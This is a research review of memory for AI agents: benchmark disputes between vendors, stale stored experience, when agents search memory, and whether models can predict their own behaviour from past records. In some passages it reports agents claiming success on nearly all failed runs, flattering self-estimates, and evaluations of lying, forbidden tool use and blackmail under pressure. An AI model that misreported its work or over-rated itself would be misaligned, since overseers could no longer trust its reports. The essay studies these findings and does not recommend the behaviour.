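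The memory system receives the records one at a time. When a question arrives, it returns up to 200,000 tokens of evidence, and a fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers from that evidence.

| Memory method | 100 records | About 500 records | Seconds per search, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Search of the original records | 42.8% | 38.1% | 0.1 |
| Search of the records and notes on them | 51.0% | 45.9% | 0.3 |
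| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 57.0% | 25.8 |
| Codex, searching the records as files | 69.9% | 68.7% | 185.8 |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 70.1% | 139.9 |

Wu and colleagues built both AgentRunbook systems. AgentRunbook-R searches separate collections of observations, events and lessons. The other system gives Codex a guide to the files and some scripts for inspecting them. The two Codex methods used GPT-5.4-mini to gather evidence, while AgentRunbook-R used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

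Recurring problems were the hardest topic for most methods. On the larger version, AgentRunbook-C answered 44.9% of those questions correctly. Codex got 51.7% even when it received only the relevant files and answered directly. An agent can therefore have the record of a failure and still not work out what a colleague should do differently.

### Why companies' scores conflict

Companies that sell memory systems often publish much higher scores, and they dispute each other's results. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) compared the Mem0 company's product with competitors, including Zep, on LoCoMo, a test about long conversations between two fictional people. It reported scores of about 68% for Mem0's best version and 66% for Zep.

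Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* argued that Mem0 had set up Zep's software incorrectly by giving both speakers the user role and putting dates in the message text instead of the date field. Zep's own run scored 75.14%, after Zep corrected a mistake in its first calculation. Zep also pointed out that in Mem0's results, a model that read the whole conversation scored about 73%, better than Mem0.

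Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) questioned another part of the comparison, Mem0's test of MemGPT on LoCoMo. Letta's researchers, who created MemGPT, couldn't work out how Mem0 had run the test, and they reported that Mem0 didn't answer their requests for an explanation. When Letta put the LoCoMo conversations in ordinary files and let an agent search them, the agent scored 74.0%. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) cites public reports from users who ran Mem0's benchmark code and couldn't reproduce the published scores.

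*We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 wrong entries in the test's answer key for 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One entry requires the system to name a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption describes a red sports car. Annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found errors at a similar rate, in 19 of 314 questions.

The language model that marks the answers is also lenient. When penfieldlabs gave it deliberately wrong answers on the right topic, it accepted 62.81% of them. It usually rejected answers with a wrong name or date but accepted vague ones. A system can therefore get credit for finding the right conversation even if it misses the detail.

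Because 6.4% of the answer key is wrong, a system that answered every question correctly should score about 93.6%. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* claims 94.7%, against 91.6% for Mem0. Unless Zep used a corrected key, its score must include answers that match the key's errors or that the marking model wrongly accepted. Mem0 claims 93.4% on LongMemEval, against 71.2% for Zep. These rankings are poor evidence about which product to buy, and a company would learn more by testing both on its own records.

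### Learning from earlier attempts

The second kind of gain, doing new tasks better, goes back to two systems from 2023. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, the model wrote a critique of each attempt at a task and could read it before trying again. Du reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

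Voyager, an agent built by Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft. When it wrote a routine that worked, it saved the code with a description so that it could reuse the routine or combine it with others. It reached milestones in the game's technology tree up to 15.3 times faster than earlier agents.

Many later systems store more general lessons. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes one that learns from both successes and failures. Its experiments applied lessons from one user's tasks to the tasks of another user who did very different work. The lessons improved accuracy moderately even when the system couldn't change them. When the system could change them, it did about as well as one that had started with an empty memory. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents also generally benefited from memories of other kinds of programming tasks, and a larger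 and more varied collection helped more.

In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such memories help with realistic software work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 99 bug-fixing tasks and a pool of 300 solved ones, including a related task for nearly every bug. Their system, REM, condensed each earlier attempt into a note of about 270 tokens on where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. The agent received the best-matching note at the start. If its own fix then failed a check, it also saw the edits from the earlier attempt, but only once.

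Across three runs of every task, the agent solved 24.9% without memory and 27.6% with it. It succeeded only with memory in 20 of the 297 pairs of runs, and only without memory in 12. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.22). The savings were clearer. With memory, cost fell by 17% and average time fell from 11.9 minutes to 8.8.

The form of the memory also mattered. Given the full record of the right earlier attempt, the agent didn't solve more tasks, and its price-weighted token use rose from 452,000 to 768,000 per task. The same memories that helped moderately capable models lowered the results of the strongest models tested, though that comparison used only one run per model. A strong model may find the fault by itself and gain little from a note pointing it to someone else's solution.

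Anthropic's internal search test from September 2025 also suggests a modest gain from memory. Clearing old content improved performance by 29%, and clearing plus the memory tool improved it by 39%. If both figures are relative to the same starting score, adding the tool raised the score by about 8% over clearing alone. Anthropic did not report the underlying scores or a result for the tool without clearing.

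Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* includes much larger claims from customers. The retailer Rakuten reported 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs reported that its agents verified documents 30% faster. Neither claim comes with a method, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from memory. Codex's results on LongMemEval-V2 are better evidence that agents can use ordinary files as memory, although they come from OpenAI's agent rather than Anthropic's tool.

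### When memory makes an agent worse

A note that was accurate when an agent wrote it can become harmful if the service it describes changes. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot* with a simple calendar, task list and mail service. Six models each completed a task and then a similar one. In some runs, one detail of the service changed between the two tasks without notice. For example, the calendar's field for participants was renamed from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted requests with the old name but ignored that field, so it saved the event with no participants.

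| What the documentation said | No earlier task | Earlier task, service unchanged | Earlier task, service changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of a value, but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Everything the agent needed | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Experience helped when the service stayed the same. After it changed, agents with experience did far worse than agents with none, even when the tool definition in their context included the new field name. They checked the documentation first in at most 6% of runs. One model wrote in its reasoning that it could search the documentation again but already knew the format. The problem occurred whether the experience was stored as conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills, and it got worse with more experience.

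The agents rarely noticed that they had failed. With complete documentation, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. A note based on such a report would wrongly record the run as a success.

The experiment used services that accept outdated requests, which makes failures harder to notice. Some real services do this too. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five live endpoints ignored parameters they didn't recognise. None of the six models was a leading one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger agents might check more often.

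Telling the agent about the update barely helped. Checking the result after each change did help, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Xu and colleagues also found that when the history included a check, the agents copied it with the rest of the procedure, which removed most of the harm. The coding agent could include checks in its notes too. If it wrote "moved the tables, then compared the row counts" instead of just "moved the tables", it could repeat the comparison in a later session and notice lost rows.

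A lesson can also be correct for one task and wrong for another. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science tasks. An agent without memory solved a type of task that involved finding a living thing. On the same type of task, Hermes, a system that stores step-by-step procedures, scored −100 with one model and −80 with another because it retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it exactly.

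Adding links that marked opposing procedures raised the overall ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. More abstract lessons are less likely to cause this kind of failure, but they also help less, because the agent can't carry them out directly.

Agents also copy errors. Xu and colleagues cite research by Xiong and others (2026), who found that an agent tends to produce similar output when a new task resembles an old one, so a mistake in the stored record spreads to new work. If the coding agent's record of Priya's migration left out the 300 lost rows, the migration would look successful, and a later session might turn off the consistency check again. *Memory Transfer Learning* lists three main causes of harm: false signs of success like this one, misleading examples from other kinds of work, and procedures applied in the wrong place.

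### What the scores leave out

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that LoCoMo, LongMemEval and HaluMem score a system's answers rather than its actions. The coding agent could correctly answer that the rollback script is due in April and still plan its work around March. The paper's test instead checks the state of a simulated world after the agent has acted.

*MemoryArena* (2026) also tests actions, using series of tasks in which later sessions depend on what the agent learned in earlier ones. Leading memory methods had low success rates. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on MemoryArena's travel-planning tasks whichever type of memory it used, and these scores are too low to show which type is better.

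Few questions in the main tests are about the agent itself. In LongMemEval, 56 of the 500 questions are about something the assistant said, and most of the rest are about the user. HaluMem also tests facts about the user, and LoCoMo's questions are about its two fictional speakers. LongMemEval-V2 draws on agents' failures, but its questions are about how the websites work, not how often an agent fails or what it tends to get wrong.

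None of these four tests has a category for an agent's commitments, success rate or habits, so an agent could score 95% on LongMemEval and still answer the engineer's question about migrations wrongly. The payments company could test this by asking the agent how many migrations overran and checking whether it answers 11 and mentions the 14 migrations without figures.

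## Knowing when to search and what is missing

The coding agent can mention the 14 migrations that have no figures only if it knows that the figures are missing from its notes. Psychologists use the term metamemory for knowledge of what is and isn't in one's own memory. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), which applies theories of human thinking to language models, people can judge how likely they are to recall something before they recall it, and this "feeling of knowing" influences how long they keep trying.

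A model has no such feeling about an external store. Suppose two copies of the coding agent get the same question, but only one has the note about the 300 lost rows in its store. Until a search runs, both copies have the same weights and context, so the note can't affect how either responds. Both may expect that a coding agent has lost data at some point, but that is a guess about coding agents in general.

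An empty search result looks the same whether the event never happened, the agent failed to record it, or the search missed the record.

### Four steps from an event to an answer

For a fact about its past to help, the agent must have written it down, search for it when it matters, find it and use it correctly. Suppose the chances of these steps succeeding are 80%, 70%, 85% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. These numbers are invented. The chance that all four succeed is

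$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.9 \approx 0.43$$

No single step looks terrible, yet the agent fails more than half the time.

| Step | Chance of success | Overall, if this step improves by 10 points | Overall, if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 80% | 48.2% | 53.6% |
| Searched for | 70% | 49.0% | 61.2% |
| Found | 85% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Used | 90% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

The agent's weakest step is deciding when to search, so improving that step helps most. It may also be the easiest to change, since a developer can instruct the agent to search more often. Better note-taking helps only with future events, unless someone kept the old transcripts.

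We can use the same numbers to calculate how much an empty result should lower someone's estimate. Say an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has ever lost data. If it has, a search will find the record 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and find nothing the other 32%. If it hasn't, the search will always find nothing. An empty result therefore lowers the engineer's estimate from 50% to 0.32 / (0.32 + 1), or about 24%. An engineer who started at 90% should still think it 74% likely. If the agent says no without searching, the engineer learns almost nothing.

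The step that fails most often depends on the system. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested an agent with limited storage that kept only its newest records. Of 300 questions put to a language model, the agent had already discarded the needed record for 158, and the model had the record but still answered wrongly for 38. *MemAudit* (2026) compared what a store contained with what its normal search returned, and found that the store often contained evidence that the search missed.

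In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more problems at the last step. They took 300 questions about users' histories and checked whether a simple vector search could find the session containing the answer. It could for 279, but the system had answered 220 of those wrongly. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the evidence directly, it answered about 81% of the 220 correctly. Some of these failures may still be search failures, because finding the right session doesn't guarantee that the right sentence gets into the context.

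We can learn little about the second step from these figures, because the retrieval systems in *MemTrace* fetched evidence for every question, whereas an agent at work has to realise that it should search.

### Deciding to search

Searching before every reply takes time and can make an agent's answers worse. In *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that relevant but unhelpful passages sometimes caused a model to answer incorrectly when it had the right answer without them. They looked for a way to tell in advance whether a search would help.

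They had the model answer a set of training questions with and without passages from Wikipedia. If the model did at least as well without the passages, they labelled the question as known. They dropped questions that the model got wrong both ways. For each new question, they found between 3 and 10 similar training questions by comparing embeddings, and searched Wikipedia only if too few of those were labelled as known. They also tried training a small classifier on the labels, showing the model some labelled examples, and asking the model whether it needed more information.

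| When the system searched | InstructGPT, average score | ChatGPT, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Always | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| When the model said it needed to | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| When similar past questions had needed it | 68.2 | 70.6 |

Asking the model was hardly better than using a fixed rule, but a record of its past results was a useful signal. The models tested are very old, and a current one might judge its own needs better.

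In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when it needs outside knowledge. Their method, KnowSelf, starts with tasks for which the correct action at each step is known. The agent predicts an action, and if the action is wrong, they prompt it to think again. If the second attempt is also wrong, they add a marker to the training example that means "knowledge needed", followed by a relevant rule, such as to find an object before cleaning it. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, then trained it to prefer the correct outputs to its own mistakes. When the trained model produces the marker during a task, the software fetches a rule.

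On ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, a Llama model with eight billion parameters trained this way completed 84.3% of the tasks and used a rule for 15% of its actions. The best competing method that supplied knowledge for every action completed 77.6%, and one that never supplied any completed 78.4%. The competing methods also trained the model differently, so deciding when to search may not explain the whole difference.

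The 2026 system REM needs no training and uses a much simpler signal. It shows the agent the edits from an earlier attempt only after the agent's own fix fails a check. Chen and colleagues compared this with always showing the edits, which lowered the share of tasks solved from 27.6% to 25.3% and raised price-weighted token use from 374,000 to 423,000 per task. The two policies gave different outcomes in only 19 of 297 runs, and waiting did better in 13 of them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six. An agent that never saw the edits solved 26.9% with the same token use as waiting, so waiting probably helped mainly by keeping an unhelpful record from the agent.

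Waiting for a failure before searching memory is reasonable when the agent is fixing a bug and can try again. It is a bad rule for deleting data or making promises, because by the time something fails, the agent has already deleted the rows or committed the team to a date.

When someone asks directly about an earlier session, the agent should search unless the answer is already in its context. The decision is harder when a request doesn't mention the past at all.

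*Keep It InMind* (2026) gives the example of a user who has a cat and makes a request involving lilies, which are toxic to cats. A search for lilies won't return the fact that the user has a cat. Neither will "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?", because no stored fact resembles that question. The agent has to think of cats itself, then search for one. Similarly, if an engineer asks the coding agent to schedule an import for 2 a.m., the useful note might contain only the fact that the nightly backup starts then. The agent will find it only if it first thinks that a backup could interfere with the import.

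Models have a similar problem with facts in their weights. *SocraticAgent* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that capable models could state 90–97% of the facts a problem required when asked for them separately, but used only 57–64% in their reasoning without prompting. Having the model list the relevant facts before answering improved its accuracy. The coding agent could similarly list what might go wrong with a job and search its notes for each item, though each item adds a search.

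Another option is to give the job to a second model. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a separate memory agent that follows the work and decides at set points whether to send a reminder. This can be done with a prompt alone, but the researchers also trained an open-weight model for the role, first on examples from the prompted version and then with reinforcement learning based on whether its reminders helped. They call the evidence for the trained version preliminary. With a memory agent, the working agent no longer has to recognize that a relevant note might exist, but running a second model adds to the cost.

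### When to give up

An agent that searches has to decide when to stop. In a case from *MemMA* (2026), a system was asked when Melanie went to the museum, and its memory store contained the date, 5 July 2023. A single search missed it, and the system answered "Not mentioned." A version that could search again tried five rewordings, such as "Melanie museum trip date", but its results drifted towards memories of parks, beaches and camping. The queries were so similar that they were likely to fail together, so the last four failures added little to the first as evidence that the visit never happened.

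Treating the rewordings as independent would badly overstate the evidence. If five searches each had an independent 15% chance of missing a stored record, all five would miss it less than once in 10,000 times. But if they all use the word "museum" and the record says "gallery", all five could be almost as likely to miss it as a single search. The coding agent would learn more from two searches, one for "deleted" and one for "restored", than from five searches for variants of "delete".

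Wang and Dong's system stops searching once the model judges that it has enough evidence, which works well when the answer exists. When it doesn't, the model should never find enough, so the search continues until it reaches its limit of four rounds or runs out of keywords. Concluding that there is no answer therefore tends to take more searching than finding one.

### Recalling everything and no more

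To answer questions about its own tendencies, an agent must know when it has found every relevant record. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested a version of this ability for facts stored in a model's weights. They invented thousands of diarists, each with one to eight diary entries, and fine-tuned models on the entries as separate documents. They then asked the models to recall all of a given diarist's entries in order. An answer counted only if it had the right number of entries and every entry was correct.

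The training data also included this question and its answer for 90% of the diarists, so the models could learn the task. The test used diarists from the other 10%. Small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, leaving some out or inventing extra ones. All three families of models learned to produce the right number when the models were large enough and the training data included enough diarists. The task was no harder for diarists with eight entries than for those with one.

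The models did much better when the researchers put all of a person's entries into a single training document. Flan-T5 models were almost perfect in that setup, including sizes that did poorly when the entries were separate. So a model can memorise each document and still have trouble recalling all the related ones together.

The ability doesn't carry over to an external store, because the models learned how many entries there were by training on them, and the coding agent's model never trained on its notes. But software can count the notes labelled "PROMISE:" exactly and report that there are 31, without using a language model.

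Keeping related facts together should help with a store too, though for a different reason. If the agent keeps all its promises in one file, it can open the file and read to the end. Numbering also helps, and may have helped the models, whose diary entries were all numbered. An agent that retrieves promises 1, 2 and 4 can tell that it is missing promise 3, but it can't tell whether it made another promise and never wrote it down.

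### When the store has no answer

In tests of abstention, the question is about something the history doesn't contain, and the right response is to say so. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) asks what advice a man called Manuel gave about property management companies at an investors' meetup. The conversation doesn't include that advice, and the ideal answer points this out. Such questions are usually a small part of a benchmark. Only 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions test abstention, so a system that never abstained could still score 94%.

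Long and colleagues tested abstention and a related skill, correcting a false premise. If nobody asked the coding agent to promise the design team anything, it should answer a question about such a promise by saying that it has no record of one. If an engineer says that it promised the rollback script for February, it should reply that the date in its notes was March and then April.

| System | Invented an answer about something never mentioned | Corrected a false premise | Abstained on a false premise |
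|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, reading the whole history | 10.4% | 88.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reading the whole history | 3.8% | 79.8% | 15.2% |
| BM25 keyword search | 3.4% | 76.7% | 20.3% |
| MIRIX | 2.9% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| Mem0 | 0.7% | 14.6% | 82.5% |

Mem0 scored best on missing facts (first column), possibly because it tends to abstain in general. It also abstained on most of the questions for which the history did contain a correction. Keyword search (BM25) invented answers slightly more often but was far better at correcting the user. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for BM25, MIRIX and Mem0, and a stronger model might make better use of the same memories.

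HaluMem, the 2025 test of what memory systems store, also counts wrong answers separately from missing ones. The table shows results for three of the systems it tested. GPT-4o answered the questions using the memories each system retrieved.

| System and history length | Correct | Wrong or invented | No answer because memories were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS, about 160,000 tokens | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
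| Memobase, about 160,000 tokens | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Mem0, about 160,000 tokens | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Mem0, about 1 million tokens | 28.1% | 17.3% | 54.6% |

With the longer histories, Mem0 saved almost none of the expected facts. Chen and colleagues found that this nearly doubled the share of unanswered questions, but wrong answers became slightly less common. An almost empty store may be less likely to mislead a model than one with nearly correct records. Memobase's results fit this explanation less well, since it also saved few facts but answered 30% of the questions wrong.

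### Putting a table of contents in the context

One way to give the model something like a feeling of knowing is to keep a short description of the store in its context. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, tested summaries that list the names of stored facts without their values and count how many are current, replaced, cancelled or expired. A model had to judge from the summary alone whether the store held an outdated fact that could make its answer wrong.

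The test paired each of 148 questions with three versions of a memory store. For example, one question was what to expect on the user's next trip to the Brazilian Carnival. In one version the trip was going ahead, in another the user had cancelled it, and in the third there was no trip. Because the question was the same for all three versions, a model that saw only the question could do no better than chance, which is 0.50 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

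Five language models scored between 0.76 and 0.85 when given a summary that named replaced facts but only counted cancelled and expired ones. A simple program that compared the question's embedding with the listed names scored 0.77. When the summary also named the cancelled and expired facts, the program scored 0.88 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.91. Most of the benefit came from having the right names in the list. But on questions about replaced facts, lengthening the list to 60 names cut the program's score from 0.92 to 0.74, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07.

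The results were worse with summaries from a real memory system. One system marked 5,968 entries as outdated when the correct number was about 102, and on a larger set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.71. All the stores were synthetic, and Mullick and Tüzün measured the models' judgements, not whether the judgements led to better answers. They did find that using the names to fetch outdated records retrieved 85 of the 104 relevant ones, compared with 54 for an ordinary search, and added less than half a record per question on average.

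In the coding agent's list of services, one line might be "settlement, formerly ledger-sync: 12 notes". The agent could then answer yes to "Have you worked on this service before?" without searching. At 15 tokens a line, a list of 40 services would take 600 tokens. A list with a line for each of the 1,000 notes would give more detail but take 15,000 tokens, which would cost 15 cents to read once at OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra and about 90 cents over a 50-step session with caching. Claude Code would load only the first 200 lines of that longer list.

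Someone also has to keep the list up to date, and it includes only what fits its categories. A list of services, for example, wouldn't show that the agent once lost 300 rows. If the model treats the list as complete, it may deny the loss without searching, so the list should include a note on what it covers.

### Checking first and recording empty searches

If a model habitually checks its memory, the second step depends less on its judgement. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket, and Claude's first reply requests its memory directory. The developer's software returns the names and sizes of the files, and Claude then opens the one with sample customer service guidelines. The model uses file names to decide what to open, so "refund_policies" is much more useful than "notes_17".

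Searching memory at the start of a session adds two rounds of requests before the agent begins work, even when the store has nothing relevant. The agent also may not know yet what it will need. Three hours later, someone may ask it to turn off a consistency check. A developer could require another search before the agent deletes data, disables a safeguard or makes a promise, which would put the extra requests where a mistake does the most harm.

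The agent can also record that a search found nothing. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a system in which several agents search for information together, keeps a shared list of failures, including queries that returned nothing useful. Each entry records the type of failure, the task, advice, how many times the failure has happened and when it last happened. If a failure recurs, the system strengthens its advice not to try again. This helps the agents avoid repeating each other's work.

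In a memory store, the same advice could make a mistake permanent. Suppose the coding agent searches for "settlement", misses the notes about *ledger-sync*, and writes "I have never worked on settlement". Later sessions will read this false statement and have no reason to check it. The agent could instead write "Searched the notes for 'settlement' on 3 May, no matches". That stays true and takes only a few more tokens, and the next session can see which word was tried and search for others.

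Even that note has a side effect. It contains the word "settlement", so the next keyword search for the service will return a record of the failed search. The agent can avoid this by keeping such records in a separate file and opening it only after a search finds nothing.

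## Learning one's abilities from a record of past results

Once the coding agent has found all 26 migrations with figures, it can count the 11 that overran, though a short program could do the same. The engineer probably asked because another migration is coming up, so the agent has to use its record to predict how a new job will go. An agent learns something about itself from a track record only if reading it improves such predictions. If the agent also has privileged access, it should predict better from its own record than another model would from the same record.

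### Self-descriptions that fit any model

Blandfort and Pawar tested both points. They measured how often models behaved in a particular way under various conditions, asked the models to predict those rates, and compared the two. In one of their nine evaluations, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer after a user insists on a different one.

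Two more evaluations use exam questions. One measures accuracy, and the other measures how often a model picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Others cover demographic bias, the use of forbidden tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail. Two final evaluations use a simulated airline, where the model serves customers and may break company policy or pass the customer to a human.

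The study tested six small and mid-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last three each ran with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated or if the model predicts the same rate for every condition. The score does not depend on the overall level, so a model whose predictions are all 20 points too low can still get 1.

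The main control replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". A model with some self-knowledge should predict its own behaviour better when the question is about itself.

| How the prediction was made | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself | +0.04 |
| The model describes AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model reads its own measured history | +0.19 |
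| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same history | +0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions and predicts its own behaviour | +0.24 |
| The model sees the same questions and predicts AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models see the same questions and predict their own behaviour | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

Without any further information, the models' self-descriptions were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would never give in to the user on any subject. Even when the models saw the exact questions, asking them to predict how AI agents in general would behave worked at least as well as asking them to predict their own behaviour. Each model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

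The one clear effect of the word "you" was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. On the accuracy test, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher. The leading models weren't detectably better than the smaller ones at describing themselves, though the study was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

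### The same record with another reader

The history test most closely resembles an agent with a memory. On eight of the nine evaluations, each model saw its measured rates for some conditions and predicted the rates for others. Seeing this record raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same history and the name of the model that produced it, reached +0.28. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.19.

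Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at reading such records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read the histories of all six, including its own, on five of the evaluations. The models scored +0.24 on their own histories and +0.25 on the others'. Telling a model whose history it was reading made no difference. The comparison left out the three leading models, so they could still have an advantage with their own records, but these results show no sign of one.

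Another model with the same notes should do about as well as the agent, so the payments company doesn't have to rely on the agent's reading of them.

Even +0.28 is a weak correlation, accounting for only about 8% of the variation. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour gave much better predictions, although it used no information about the model being predicted. The average predicted exam accuracy very well (+0.83), where models mostly find the same subjects hard, but failed to predict breaches of airline policy (−0.09), where models differ a lot, although each score there is based on only seven conditions. If the coding agent's overruns come from something peculiar to that agent, the company can't learn about them from other agents' results.

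### Marked answers and plain counts

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, studied ability instead of behaviour. They tested 27 open and 6 proprietary vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on tasks such as counting objects, reading charts and solving geometry problems. Before answering any test questions, each model saw two examples of a task and predicted how many of 100 new questions it would get right.

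The 26 open models that followed the answer format predicted they would score 84% on average, but scored 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their scores, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 18 points less than it achieved. A model can also predict its average well and still be wrong about particular tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and scored 87%, but the task it predicted it would do worst on was one of its best, at 94%.

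Kim and Moon then gave the open models a record of 2, 5 or 15 earlier questions of the same kind, with the models' answers. In one version, the record marked each answer right or wrong. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points. Without a record, the gap was 22.0.

| Questions in the record | Answers with marks | Answers without marks | Only the number correct | Repeating the record's accuracy, without asking the model |
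|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 8.7 |

Showing the models 15 of their answers with marks cut the error by almost 10 points, while showing the same answers without marks cut it by only about 3, so the models could hardly tell from their answers which ones were wrong. With 15 questions, a single line giving the number correct worked as well as the full record. With two questions, that line didn't help, which is unsurprising because two answers can only give an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%.

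Even with 15 marked answers, the models' predictions were worse than those of a program that repeated the record's accuracy. Overconfidence explains part of the gap. When the prompt stated how many answers were correct and a model predicted a different percentage, its prediction was higher than the record's accuracy 89% of the time. The models also lacked enough independent knowledge of their abilities to correct a wrong record. When Kim and Moon told each model that another model's record was its own, all 26 models moved their predictions towards that record.

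In these tests, the record covered the same kind of task as the prediction. An agent that knows its weaknesses should also be able to anticipate them on kinds of task it hasn't tried. To test this, Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their accuracy on some kinds of task, then asked them to predict it on others. The predictions were 13 to 16 points too high on average before training and within about 2 points of the true figure afterwards.

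But when the trained models were asked which of two unfamiliar tasks they would do better on, they were right only 48% to 68% of the time. Picking the task on which other models had higher average accuracy was right for 94% to 96% of the pairs. The trained models had learned how good they were overall, but not which tasks were hard for them. Training a model on another model's results taught it that model's overall level instead, which confirms that models learn this level from the outcomes in their training data.

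An agent that knows only its overall level of ability will struggle to decide which tasks to hand to a stronger system. Kim and Moon scored the order in which models would hand over tasks, with 0 for a random order and 1 for the best possible order. Training the three models on their own results raised their average score from 0.10 to 0.59, but training them on another model's results raised it almost as much, to 0.49. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from learning which tasks are hard for models in general.

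### Overconfidence after failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether failure changes what a model decides to do. They first asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

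They then offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code passed every test and lost $1 if it didn't. With a chance of success *p*, the expected profit is

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot 1 = 2p - 1$$

The researchers chose tasks with an average *p* of 0.5, so a model that accepted every contract would break even. A model that believed its chance of success was 70% would expect to earn 40 cents per contract and would accept them all. A model with perfect judgement would accept only the half it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the context, and the researchers told the model in the prompt to learn from its failures.

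Across 512 series, Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more cautious. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 also saw failures but hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models kept predicting a success rate above 50%.

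The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their ability to tell which contracts they could complete improved only slightly, but they already had some of this ability, so becoming more cautious was enough to make them decline a good share of the contracts they would have failed. As with the vision-language models, experience of failure mostly taught these models how capable they were overall.

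The contracts couldn't show much about weaknesses specific to one model. Barkan and colleagues drew them from tasks that all the original models had solved and tasks that they had all failed, so a model could do well just by knowing which tasks are hard for all models. The models also had to decide without hidden reasoning, and might have chosen better with it.

A model also found out whether it could do a task only if it accepted the contract. Unlike an overconfident model, which soon gets evidence of its mistake, a model that declines too often gets no such correction. The same could happen to the coding agent if it started refusing large migrations after a few bad ones.

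In a third experiment, ten models worked through 499 realistic bug-fixing tasks, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model had to estimate its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the predictions to improve as the models learned more about the task. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing than after their first step.

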